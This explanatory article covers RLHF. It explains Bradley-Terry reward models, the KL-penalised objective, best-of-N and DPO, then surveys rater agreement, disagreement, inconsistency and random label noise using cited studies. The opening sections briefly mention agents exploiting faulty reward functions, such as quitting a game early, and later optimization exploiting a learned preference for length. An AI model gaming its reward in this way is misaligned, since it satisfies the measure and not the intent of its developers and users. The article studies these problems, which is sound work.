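# How the quality, quantity and bias of human feedback shape models trained with RLHF

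## How human comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. For language models, a person usually reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use thousands of these judgements to train a second model to predict which responses people will prefer, then use its predictions to train the language model further. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and Anthropic used it for Claude.

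Learning from human comparisons is older than chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work on preference-based reinforcement learning that two groups published independently in 2011. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that gives a number to whatever the system does. Such rules are hard to write, and systems trained on faulty ones exploit the faults. Some agents, for example, have quit a game early to avoid losing points. With comparisons, the designer doesn't have to write the rule. Most people can say which of two answers is clearer, even though nobody has a formula for a clear or a kind answer.

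The drawback is dependence on the people who judge the responses. In this procedure, the model learns what users want only through the judges' labels, which also reflect their mistakes and personal tastes. The labels are also few compared with the range of things users ask.

### From a label to a score

RLHF starts from a language model already trained on large amounts of text and then, in most cases, on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the thing that chooses actions, and this starting model is the reference policy.

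Suppose a language model produces two responses to the prompt "Why does my bread come out dense?" Response A is "Your dough probably hasn't risen long enough. Let it double in size before baking." Response B has eight paragraphs with headings, covers every possible cause, and gives the same advice in the sixth paragraph. A rater (many papers write "annotator" or "labeller") reads both and picks one. The prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice, called the label, make up one comparison.

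Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes some rating screens with a five-point scale that allows ties and others with an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a single bit, so "slightly better" and "far better" count the same. The label is also only relative, so both responses may be wrong and the chosen one merely less wrong.

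To turn such bits into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a score r, and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Solving the formula for the score gap gives the logarithm of the odds. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, the odds are 0.8 to 0.2, and the gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. An even split gives a gap of zero. Only the gaps matter, not the scores themselves. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that training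 should produce.

The reward model is the network that produces these scores. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training minimizes the loss

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

An untrained reward model that scores A and B equally has a loss of 0.69 on the bread comparison. Once it scores A higher by 1.39, the loss falls to 0.22 for each rater who chose A and rises to 1.61 for each rater who chose B. With an 80:20 split, the average is 0.50, the lowest that any gap can give. A gap of 3 would raise the average to 0.65 because the loss on the minority's labels would be so large. The split among raters therefore determines which gap minimises the loss. If every label favoured A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew.

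In practice, a pair often gets only one label, so a preference rate such as 80% can't be observed for that pair. The reward model has to estimate it by combining labels from other pairs with similar features.

### From a score to a policy

The last stage adjusts the language model so that its responses score well. Pushing for score alone would be risky, because the reward model is accurate only for text of roughly the kind that raters compared. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from its starting point:

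maximize: expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far apart their distributions of responses are. It is the average, over responses that π produces, of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where x is the prompt and y the response. The weight β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a small β gives the reward more influence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also preserves variety and keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

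One update goes roughly as follows. The policy generates a response about dense bread, and the reward model scores it. The training program subtracts β times the log-ratio for that response from the score, then changes the policy's weights so that responses with a higher net score than usual become more likely and the rest less likely. The standard algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

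The objective has an exact solution on paper. Training has nothing left to gain once every response has the same net score, that is, once each bit of extra reward is cancelled by the penalty for having made that response more probable. Solving for π gives

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for text, and so real training only approaches this policy.

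In the formula, lowering β makes the ideal policy give higher-scoring answers more often. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, and A scores 1.39 higher than B. At β = 1, the ideal policy gives A four times as often as B, which matches the raters' 80:20 split. At β = 0.5, with the same ratings, the ratio is 16 to 1 and A's share rises to 94%.

### Two shortcuts: best-of-N and DPO

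Best-of-N does not change the language model's weights. The reference policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work through a case with two equally likely responses, one of which scores higher. The better one is chosen unless all N draws produce the worse one, so its probability is 1 − 1/2^N. For N = 4 that is 94%, about the same as β = 0.5 gave above. This probability is the same whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 5. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that both methods reweight the reference policy in favour of high-scoring responses, and that best-of-N does so with a power function of a response's rank. Raising N therefore has a similar effect to lowering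 β, since both increase optimization pressure.

Papers often give the KL divergence between best-of-N and the reference policy as ln N − (N−1)/N. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound. With two equally likely responses and N = 4, the formula gives 0.64, but the true divergence is 0.46. The formula is close when every possible response is very improbable, as with long texts, and N is not too large. They also show that best-of-N's win rate against the reference policy, when judged by the same reward used to select responses, cannot exceed N/(N+1).

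Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the closed-form solution and turn it around, so that the policy expresses the reward: r(x,y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x). The awkward Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes their difference. What remains is a loss that needs only the comparisons and the two policies:

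−ln σ(β ln(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The model does not have to generate new text during training, so DPO needs much less computation. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO-based training on sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue. But DPO relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption and the same labels as training with a reward model, so removing the reward model does not correct bad comparisons.

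### Error, bias and disagreement

All of these methods treat a split vote as a measurement of how much better one response is, though it often reflects something else. Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers about bread, and 60 choose B, the long one. The best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in B's favour, whatever caused the split.

One possibility is random error. Nearly everyone would prefer B on a careful reading, but many raters were tired, skimmed, or hit the wrong button. Such mistakes don't systematically favour either response, so they pull every tally towards 50:50. Collecting more labels makes the tally more stable, and B still comes out ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. But B's lead remains smaller than it would be if everyone read carefully, however many labels the developer collects.

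Systematic bias could produce the same 60 votes. Raters might find A more useful if they tried both answers at home, but the other answer's eight paragraphs and headings may make it look more expert. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this bias toward length among the common faults of preference data, along with a bias toward fluent but incorrect answers. Adding raters with the same bias only makes the wrong result more certain. Because the bias recurs on other prompts, the reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores, which later optimization can exploit. The bias need not be a fixed trait of the rater, either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work push labels in a consistent direction.

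The split can also arise without anyone making a mistake. Sixty of the raters may be beginners who want to understand what can go wrong, while the other forty bake every week and want the likeliest fix. Each would choose the same answer again. The pooled gap of 0.41 then describes a mild preference that none of the hundred raters holds. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that pooling in such cases determines which interpretations of a question reach the learning system.

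Random error, a steady preference for length, and differences between beginners and experts need different remedies, but the tally alone can't show which is present. Asking the same rater again after a week exposes random error but not a preference for length, which will recur. Detecting that preference requires varying the length while keeping the advice the same. Separating beginners from experts requires knowing who the raters are. Even with these checks, whether a preference counts as bias or taste depends on what the developer wants. A preference for long answers is bias only if the model should not be rewarded for length.

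In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement can fairly be treated as mere error when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views on it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. They think that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions, but that value-laden questions often do not. Some raters may have no preference and click only because they have to answer. Others may read the instructions differently. If "helpful" means informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, their votes will split even if their values are identical. Clearer instructions would fix that split, but if the raters' values really differ, someone has to decide whose preference the model should follow.

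### Where developers still use human comparisons

Much training no longer uses human raters. For mathematics and code, developers can use a program to check answers and reward the correct ones. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes recent work on open-ended tasks in which an AI judge grades each response against a list of written criteria. AI models also label comparisons directly. Lambert's 2026 lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* calls AI feedback the default and gives rough costs of $1 to $10 or more for a human comparison and under one cent for an AI one.

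Human comparisons are still used where answers can't be checked and AI judges are least reliable. Lambert cites research in which the best mixture sends the hard cases to people and most of the rest to a model, and he reports that the leading labs still treat their human preference data as a "competitive moat". People also supply the reference labels used to evaluate AI judges. Lambert's textbook warns that length, formatting and flattery all sway human raters, so the rule of thumb he repeats from the field, that human data is "high-noise, low-bias" and AI data the reverse, understates the bias in human data. Only the companies that train current models know how much of the preference data behind them comes from people.

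## Errors, unstable judgements and disagreement in preference data

With only one label on most comparisons, developers can't tell whether another rater, or the same rater on another day, would have chosen the same response. To find out, they have to pay for repeated labels on at least some comparisons.

### How often raters agree

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts and collected the labels carefully. They hired labellers through a freelancing platform and two labelling firms, gave them paid training, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to say before seeing the original post, then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. Between 10 and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared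 pool, which the researchers used to measure agreement.

Labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the comparisons in the training data, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For summaries from one of the smaller models, where the researchers had labelled the most pairs themselves, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points) and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Given these margins of error, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

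Agreement also depended on which summaries were being compared. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% when one was written by a human and the other by a weaker model. Agreement reached about 95% after they discussed the comparisons. Some of the original disagreement must have come from one person missing details, although people may also give way to each other in discussion.

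Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared in-house annotators at the Chinese company Baichuan, who had several rounds of training, with members of the public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of responses and could call a tie. Their verdicts matched on 70% of the pairs, and they chose opposite winners on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. In the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. Most of the disagreement was about whether the responses differed enough to matter. If ties were not allowed, raters would have to guess in many of those cases, and some of the guesses would look like disagreements about which response was better.

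The same test included an AI judge, which agreed with the trained annotators 64% of the time. Yan and colleagues present this as a drop from the 70% agreement between the two human groups, but the comparison is unfair to the AI judge because its 85 pairs came mainly from cases on which those groups had disagreed. On those 85 pairs, it agreed with the public raters only 44% of the time.

### What kappa corrects for

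Raw agreement can look high when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two people check responses for harmful content, and each marks 90% of them safe without reading. They will still agree on 82% of the responses (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that would arise by chance from how often each rater uses each answer:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

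The two careless checkers get a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. If labellers choose the left-hand and right-hand summaries equally often, an agreement rate of 72% corresponds to a kappa of 0.44.

Quadratically weighted kappa measures agreement on an ordered scale by weighting each mismatch by the square of the distance between the two answers. Treating all mismatches alike would lose information, because "slightly better" is closer to "significantly better" than to "significantly worse". On a five-step scale from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", neighbouring answers count 1 and a complete reversal counts 16. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average weighted mismatch observed to the average expected by chance.

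Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, report weighted kappa for two public datasets with several raters per pair. It is 0.268 for MultiPref, where four people compared each pair directly, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each response separately from 1 to 5. The squared distance between raters was therefore about 73% of the level expected by chance in MultiPref and 61% in HelpSteer2. Both kappas are low, and because the rating methods differ, it is risky to conclude that HelpSteer2's raters are more reliable.

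A high kappa would not prove that labels are good either, because kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for biases that raters share. For example, two raters who always choose the longer response have a kappa of 1 if the longer response appears on each side of the screen about equally often.

### Where the 20–40% noise estimate comes from

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, state that 20 to 40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy, which they define as disagreeing with the ground truth. They support the estimate with a table of noise rates from earlier papers. Only one row concerns human raters, and they attribute its rate of 19 to 37% to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

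Zheng and colleagues measured agreement between raters, not an error rate. They asked people to compare chatbot answers to 80 multi-turn questions and found that two people agreed 81% of the time without ties and 63% with ties included. Subtracting each figure from 100 gives 19 and 37, which is almost certainly how the range arose. Its two ends describe the same kind of votes counted in two ways. Part of the gap between them comes from chance, since a third option makes it harder to agree by luck. If raters used every option equally often, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.62 without ties and 0.45 with them. Gao and colleagues also attribute the votes to crowd workers, whereas Zheng and colleagues describe them as expert votes, so the disagreement can't show how far crowd workers were from an expert truth.

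The other rows of the table give rates from 15% to about 41% for AI judges and reward models. These rates mostly measure how often a machine's choice differs from a human label. If 17% of human labels were wrong, a flawless reward model would appear wrong 17% of the time.

Even if carelessness caused every disagreement, the disagreement rate would not equal the error rate. Suppose each rater independently picks the wrong response with probability ε. Two raters disagree when exactly one of them errs, so

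disagreement rate = 2ε(1 − ε)

The 28% disagreement among the summary labellers would then imply an error rate of about 17%, and the 19% disagreement in Zheng and colleagues' data an error rate of about 11%. Both rates are well below the headline estimate.

Sincere differences, like those between the beginners and the regular bakers, can produce the same numbers without any errors. If 83% of people prefer one response in each pair and 17% prefer the other, two people chosen at random will also disagree 28% of the time. The weakness of the 20–40% estimate does not affect Gao and colleagues' experiments, because they chose the rates at which they added errors to the labels.

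### What raters disagree about

To study why raters disagree, Zhang and colleagues selected pairs on which raters chose different winners, leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The usual release of HelpSteer2 drops samples with high disagreement, and both datasets had previously come with only the combined labels, so most users would not have seen these disagreements.

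The researchers read 100 such pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes, which they grouped into four classes. The table shows how often they found each cause. A pair can have more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Which reading of an unclear prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
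| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements and broken output | 14% | 24% |

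One user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response described the server in the first person, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are fair readings of the request. Another user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Raters often disagree about how much detail they want, so an average preference for longer answers can hide a sizeable group who want the short one.

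Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences explain most disagreements, and that factors such as complexity, length or unclear prompts influenced over 75% of them. Model errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Some raters missed these errors or considered them less serious than others did, so even this category mixes careless reading with differences of judgement.

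The evidence for the causes of disagreement is indirect, because the researchers inferred them from the responses and did not ask the raters for their reasons. If one answer is seven times as long as the other, length seems like a good explanation for a split vote, but a rater who clicked at random could have produced the same split. The researchers also agreed only moderately when they assigned causes independently, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They did establish that most split votes have a reasonable explanation other than carelessness, so a developer can't just count the minority's labels as errors.

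### When the same rater gives different answers

Disagreement between people doesn't show whether each of them has a stable view. Ghafouri and colleagues take this question from survey research. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found low correlations on several issues. Many respondents seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

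Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a non-attitude. A developer can learn nothing about the rater's values from it, and they recommend dropping it or giving it less weight. With a constructed preference, the rater weighs real considerations but forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out. The same rater may find a neutral reply about a controversial celebrity balanced on Monday and evasive on Thursday. For constructed preferences, they recommend asking the question in a better way and using the answer with caution.

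A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the rating process, such as a confusing task or an unread response, and the remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters. A genuine preference, even a weak one, stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings, fits the rater's related views and predicts the rater's actual choices. In this classification, the types are regions of a spectrum, and one answer can show features of several.

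Repeating a question can expose many of these problems, but not all. Raters who read "helpful" in different ways can each be perfectly consistent.

#### Repeated items in PRISM

PRISM is a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a scale up to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched it for pairs of nearly identical prompts that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. In their main table, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) fit this description. A later table gives 55% at the same similarity threshold, from about 44,000 pairs, and they do not reconcile the two figures.

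Neither figure measures inconsistency alone. The search matched prompts, and the responses were also identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the rest, the rater may have given different scores because one answer was better than the other.

A stricter search, which required the same rater, prompt, response and model, left 44 cases. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored an accurate explanation about burying a geocache (a container hidden for other people to find) at 89 one time and 15 the other. Of the 44 cases, 25 were classified as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

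The examples can't show how common non-attitudes are because, as the paper acknowledges, it includes only cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. The classification also depends partly on the researchers' view of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They thought this implausible for greetings, so they classified all 18 inconsistent cases with generic content as non-attitudes, although a careless click or a misread scale could have produced the same scores.

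A score is also harder to repeat than a choice. A rater who uses the 100-point scale more generously one day than the next may still rank two responses in the same order. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task than answering a question about abstract preferences. PRISM therefore gives a reason to repeat comparisons in RLHF datasets, but it does not show what error rate they would find.

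#### Changes of wording in PluriHarms

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. No one rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues checked consistency using seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged that the prompts in three pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four pairs one prompt was more harmful. The overall inconsistency rate they report, 36%, combines all seven pairs, so it includes differences that a careful rater should record.

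The three equivalent pairs make a better test. In 71% of the 281 judgements, the two scores differed by no more than 15 points, and in 17% they differed by more than 30. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to nearly the same request phrased in different technical terms. In the four unequal pairs, 8% of judgements put the less harmful prompt ahead by more than 15 points. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, so another reader might count some of these cases differently.

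When rewording a question changes individual raters' scores, the changes can cancel out in the group average or shift it. Between two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes almost cancelled out, and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor prompts, 24% changed their score by more than 30 points, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. The wording moved the group in one direction, so more raters of the same kind would have reproduced the shift.

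### The 18.6% of changed harm classifications

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, from harmful to harmless or the other way round. They measured how much each rater's scores varied across prompts with the same harm theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than repeating questions. They then divided that variation by the variation expected in a random selection of the same rater's scores, and treated a high ratio as inconsistency.

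Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. If the ratio measures unreliability, then unreliable raters are more permissive, and their errors do not cancel out.

But the ratio can be high for a good reason. One privacy prompt may ask how schools store grades, while another asks for a child's personal details. A rater who distinguishes them will have more varied scores than one who gives every privacy prompt 95. A rater who scores almost everything in a theme near the top of the scale also has little room to vary. Part of the link between consistency and severity may therefore come from the paper's definition of consistency.

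The details of the filtering make the 18.6% harder to interpret. The paper's conclusion describes removing only the most inconsistent raters, but its appendix describes keeping the half with ratios below the median. The paper compares the verdicts of simulated five-rater panels drawn from each half with those of panels drawn from all raters. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't give the total number of prompts, or how many verdicts would change with a randomly chosen half. Different small panels will sometimes reach different verdicts on any prompt with an average score near 50. The result shows that verdicts depend on who is on the panel, but not that the filtered verdicts are more accurate.

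### Whether an unstable choice is still useful

A developer could reply that people don't need fixed opinions for their labels to be useful. Suppose a rater would choose A over B 75% of the time, depending on mood and which details stood out. Any single answer is unreliable, but the 75% is a real fact about the rater. In the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a score gap between A and B of ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10. The model already allows for varying choices, and many such labels together would reveal a weak preference for A.

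Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for many constructed preferences. They object when the variation reflects no preference, or when the choice depends on something the model should not learn, such as the order of the responses or the wording of the prompt.

These two exceptions have different consequences. If a rater has no preference between two greetings and picks each half the time, the best-fitting score gap is zero, which correctly represents indifference. Such labels waste money and can mislead a reward model trained on only one label per pair, but they do not favour either greeting in the long run. If the rater tends to pick whichever greeting comes first, the error is systematic. Showing the responses in random order would cancel the effect of that habit, but not the effect of a reaction to the response itself, such as alarm at a technical term.

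Evidence from the summarization project supports keeping many doubtful labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model, though less than high-confidence ones did. Removing the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help. Asking more people improved the labels, as the majority choice of three labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. These results come from a task with a source text and detailed instructions, and may not carry over to questions about politics or harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting raters by the paper's measures produces a better reward model.

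Screening out inconsistent raters in advance looks unpromising. In the PluriHarms data, age, education, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency between raters. Inconsistencies also persisted among people who passed attention checks. The researchers suggest instead that developers repeat 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. Repeating items would identify raters who answer almost at random, but it would not show whether they had no opinion or were forming a new one each time.

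### The rater's state during the work

A rater's own condition may affect their judgements. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that people who label under sustained stress or distress come to reward different responses than they otherwise would, such as ones that offer strong emotional validation early on.

The paper's formal argument averages over raters' states. Suppose raters at ease choose a warm response over a plain one half the time, raters under strain choose it 70% of the time, and strained raters supply 30% of the labels. The warm response then wins 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 56% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to these labels would score it 0.24 higher than the plain one, although raters at ease have no preference between the two. If some states favoured warmth and others favoured plainness equally often, the effects would cancel like ordinary noise.

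Conditions that many raters share, such as heavy workloads or earlier shifts spent reading disturbing material, could bias their judgements in the same direction. The raters might then agree more than usual, so a quality check based on agreement would miss the problem.

So far this effect is only a proposal. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* sets out five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but does not measure the effect. It notes that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, and that much less covers people who compare chatbot responses. The effect may carry over, since the same workers may move between these jobs, but public datasets rarely include the records needed to check, such as hours worked, breaks and previous assignments. A company with those records could test the idea by giving the same comparisons to the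 same raters early and late in a demanding assignment and checking whether their choices shift in a common direction.

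## What random labelling errors do, and how training can allow for them

Careless mistakes are the simplest fault in preference data, because anyone who knows how often they happen can calculate what they do. Suppose a share p of raters prefer response A to response B, and each label has a probability ε of coming out reversed, whatever the two responses contain. A vote for A can come from a rater who prefers A and records it correctly, or from one who prefers B and makes a mistake:

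observed share for A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

If p is 0.8 and ε is 0.2, correct votes contribute 64 percentage points and mistaken votes 4, so A wins 68% of the labels. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to A's lead:

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If each preference label has a probability ε of being flipped at random, the preferred response's lead in the share of labels is, on average, multiplied by 1 − 2ε. That response stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, and evenly matched responses remain tied.

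### What happens to the scores

The Bradley-Terry score gap between A and B therefore falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Strong preferences shrink the most:

| True preference for A | Gap with no errors | Gap with 20% flipped | Gap with 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the reward gap between two answers can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, even when every rater prefers the same answer. A reward model trained on these labels therefore scores terrible answers too close to mediocre ones.

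Because the shrinkage is uneven, the labels no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose A scores 2 above B, and B scores 2 above C. At a 20% flip rate, the labels imply a gap of 0.99 between A and B, and the same between B and C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between A and C should be the sum of these, 1.97, but the labels imply only 1.32. No set of scores can match all three gaps, though the fitted scores still rank the responses correctly if each pair appears equally often.

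With unlimited data, this would be a mild problem. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, the ideal policy at β = 1 would give A 68% of the time instead of the correct 80%. Lowering β to about 0.54 would bring the share back to 80%. Best-of-N would be unaffected as long as the ranking held, because it ignores the size of the reward gaps.

### How many more comparisons it takes

But data are limited, and a smaller lead takes more votes to detect. When two responses are nearly tied, the average of n votes has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. If the true preference for one response is 55%, it takes about 400 votes for its 5-point lead over 50% to equal two standard errors. If 20% of labels are flipped, the lead falls to 3 points and the same certainty takes about 1,100 votes. If 40% are flipped, the lead falls to 1 point and it takes about 10,000.

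For near-tied pairs, the number of comparisons needed grows with the error rate ε as 1/(1 − 2ε)². That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. If carelessness explained all of the summary labellers' disagreements, their error rate would be 17%, and 2.3 times as many comparisons would be needed. Errors raise the number by a larger factor for clearer preferences, because flips also make the votes more variable, but these preferences need fewer comparisons without errors. An 80% preference needs about 7 votes without errors and 27 when one label in five is flipped.

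*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) finds the same factor for a trained policy. It proves an upper limit on how far the policy's reward falls short of the best achievable, and random flips at rate ε multiply that limit by 1/(1 − 2ε). Offsetting this takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. The proof applies to a version of DPO corrected using the true error rate. It assumes a simplified policy, whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features, and a reference policy that produces varied enough responses.

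### Why real training does worse

The calculation so far assumes that the model learns the average of many votes on similar pairs. A large network can also memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones.

DPO weights each comparison by 1 minus the probability that the model gives to its label. Suppose the model gives 90% to the truly better response in every pair. A correct label then has a weight of 0.1 and a flipped one 0.9. If 10% of labels are flipped and the model can't distinguish those pairs from the rest, the updates from the two groups cancel (0.9 × 0.1 on each side) and the probability settles at 90%. But a network with billions of parameters can distinguish pairs by their wording, so it can fit every label separately, and the flipped labels have the largest weights until it has fitted them.

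Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, saw signs of this. They trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with DPO on Reddit summaries after flipping 20% of the labels. Its win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three. In a similar run with Llama-2-7B, the losses on flipped and correct pairs grew more alike as training went on, as would be expected if the model were memorizing the labels.

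In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to write positive film reviews with 40% of labels flipped. Using a smaller β did not bring the policy back to the level it reached with clean labels. This suggests that flips do more than shrink the gaps, because a smaller β would make up for shrinkage alone.

Best-of-N sampling gives a second check, because it depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so smaller gaps between scores should not affect it on their own. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary reward models and used them to pick the best of 20 responses. Flipping 40% of the labels cut the win rate by 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. The flipped labels must have made the reward models rank responses less accurately,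 which suggests that the models had too little usable data, memorized the errors, or both.

### An experiment with known error rates

Gao and colleagues used simulated raters to measure how performance changes with the error rate. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the truth. The policy was T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters. It generated eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs using the gold reward, added errors at rates from 5 to 50%, and trained the policy on the result with DPO. They then counted how often the trained policy's responses had a higher gold reward than the reference policy's. They did this for Reddit summaries and for Anthropic's dataset of helpful dialogue, repeating each experiment 5 to 10 times.

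They produced the errors in three ways. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise picks a response as the winner with probability σ(score gap/γ), so close pairs are mislabelled more often than clear ones, and a larger γ produces more errors. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each response's score and labels the higher total as the winner, which imitates an imperfect reward model.

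When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat the reference policy more than half the time at a 45% error rate, but less than half the time at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The three kinds of noise were similarly harmful at equal error rates.

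The sample-size factor helps to explain why performance falls most steeply at high error rates. For near-tied pairs, 10,000 comparisons with 10% errors carry about as much information as 6,400 clean ones. With 30% errors they are equivalent to about 1,600, with 40% to 400, and with 45% to 100. If performance rises slowly with the amount of data, most of the loss will come at high error rates. The paper's most quoted finding, that a 10-point increase in noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, applies only there. Liang and colleagues repeat it without that condition.

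"Error" also has a different meaning here than in everyday use. At γ = 1, the stochastic rule is the Bradley-Terry formula. The settings that Gao and colleagues list for each error rate imply that a rater who follows this formula would be "wrong" on a little over 20% of the summary pairs and nearly 30% of the dialogue pairs. An error rate of 20 to 30% in this experiment can therefore describe raters who behave exactly as the standard theory assumes.

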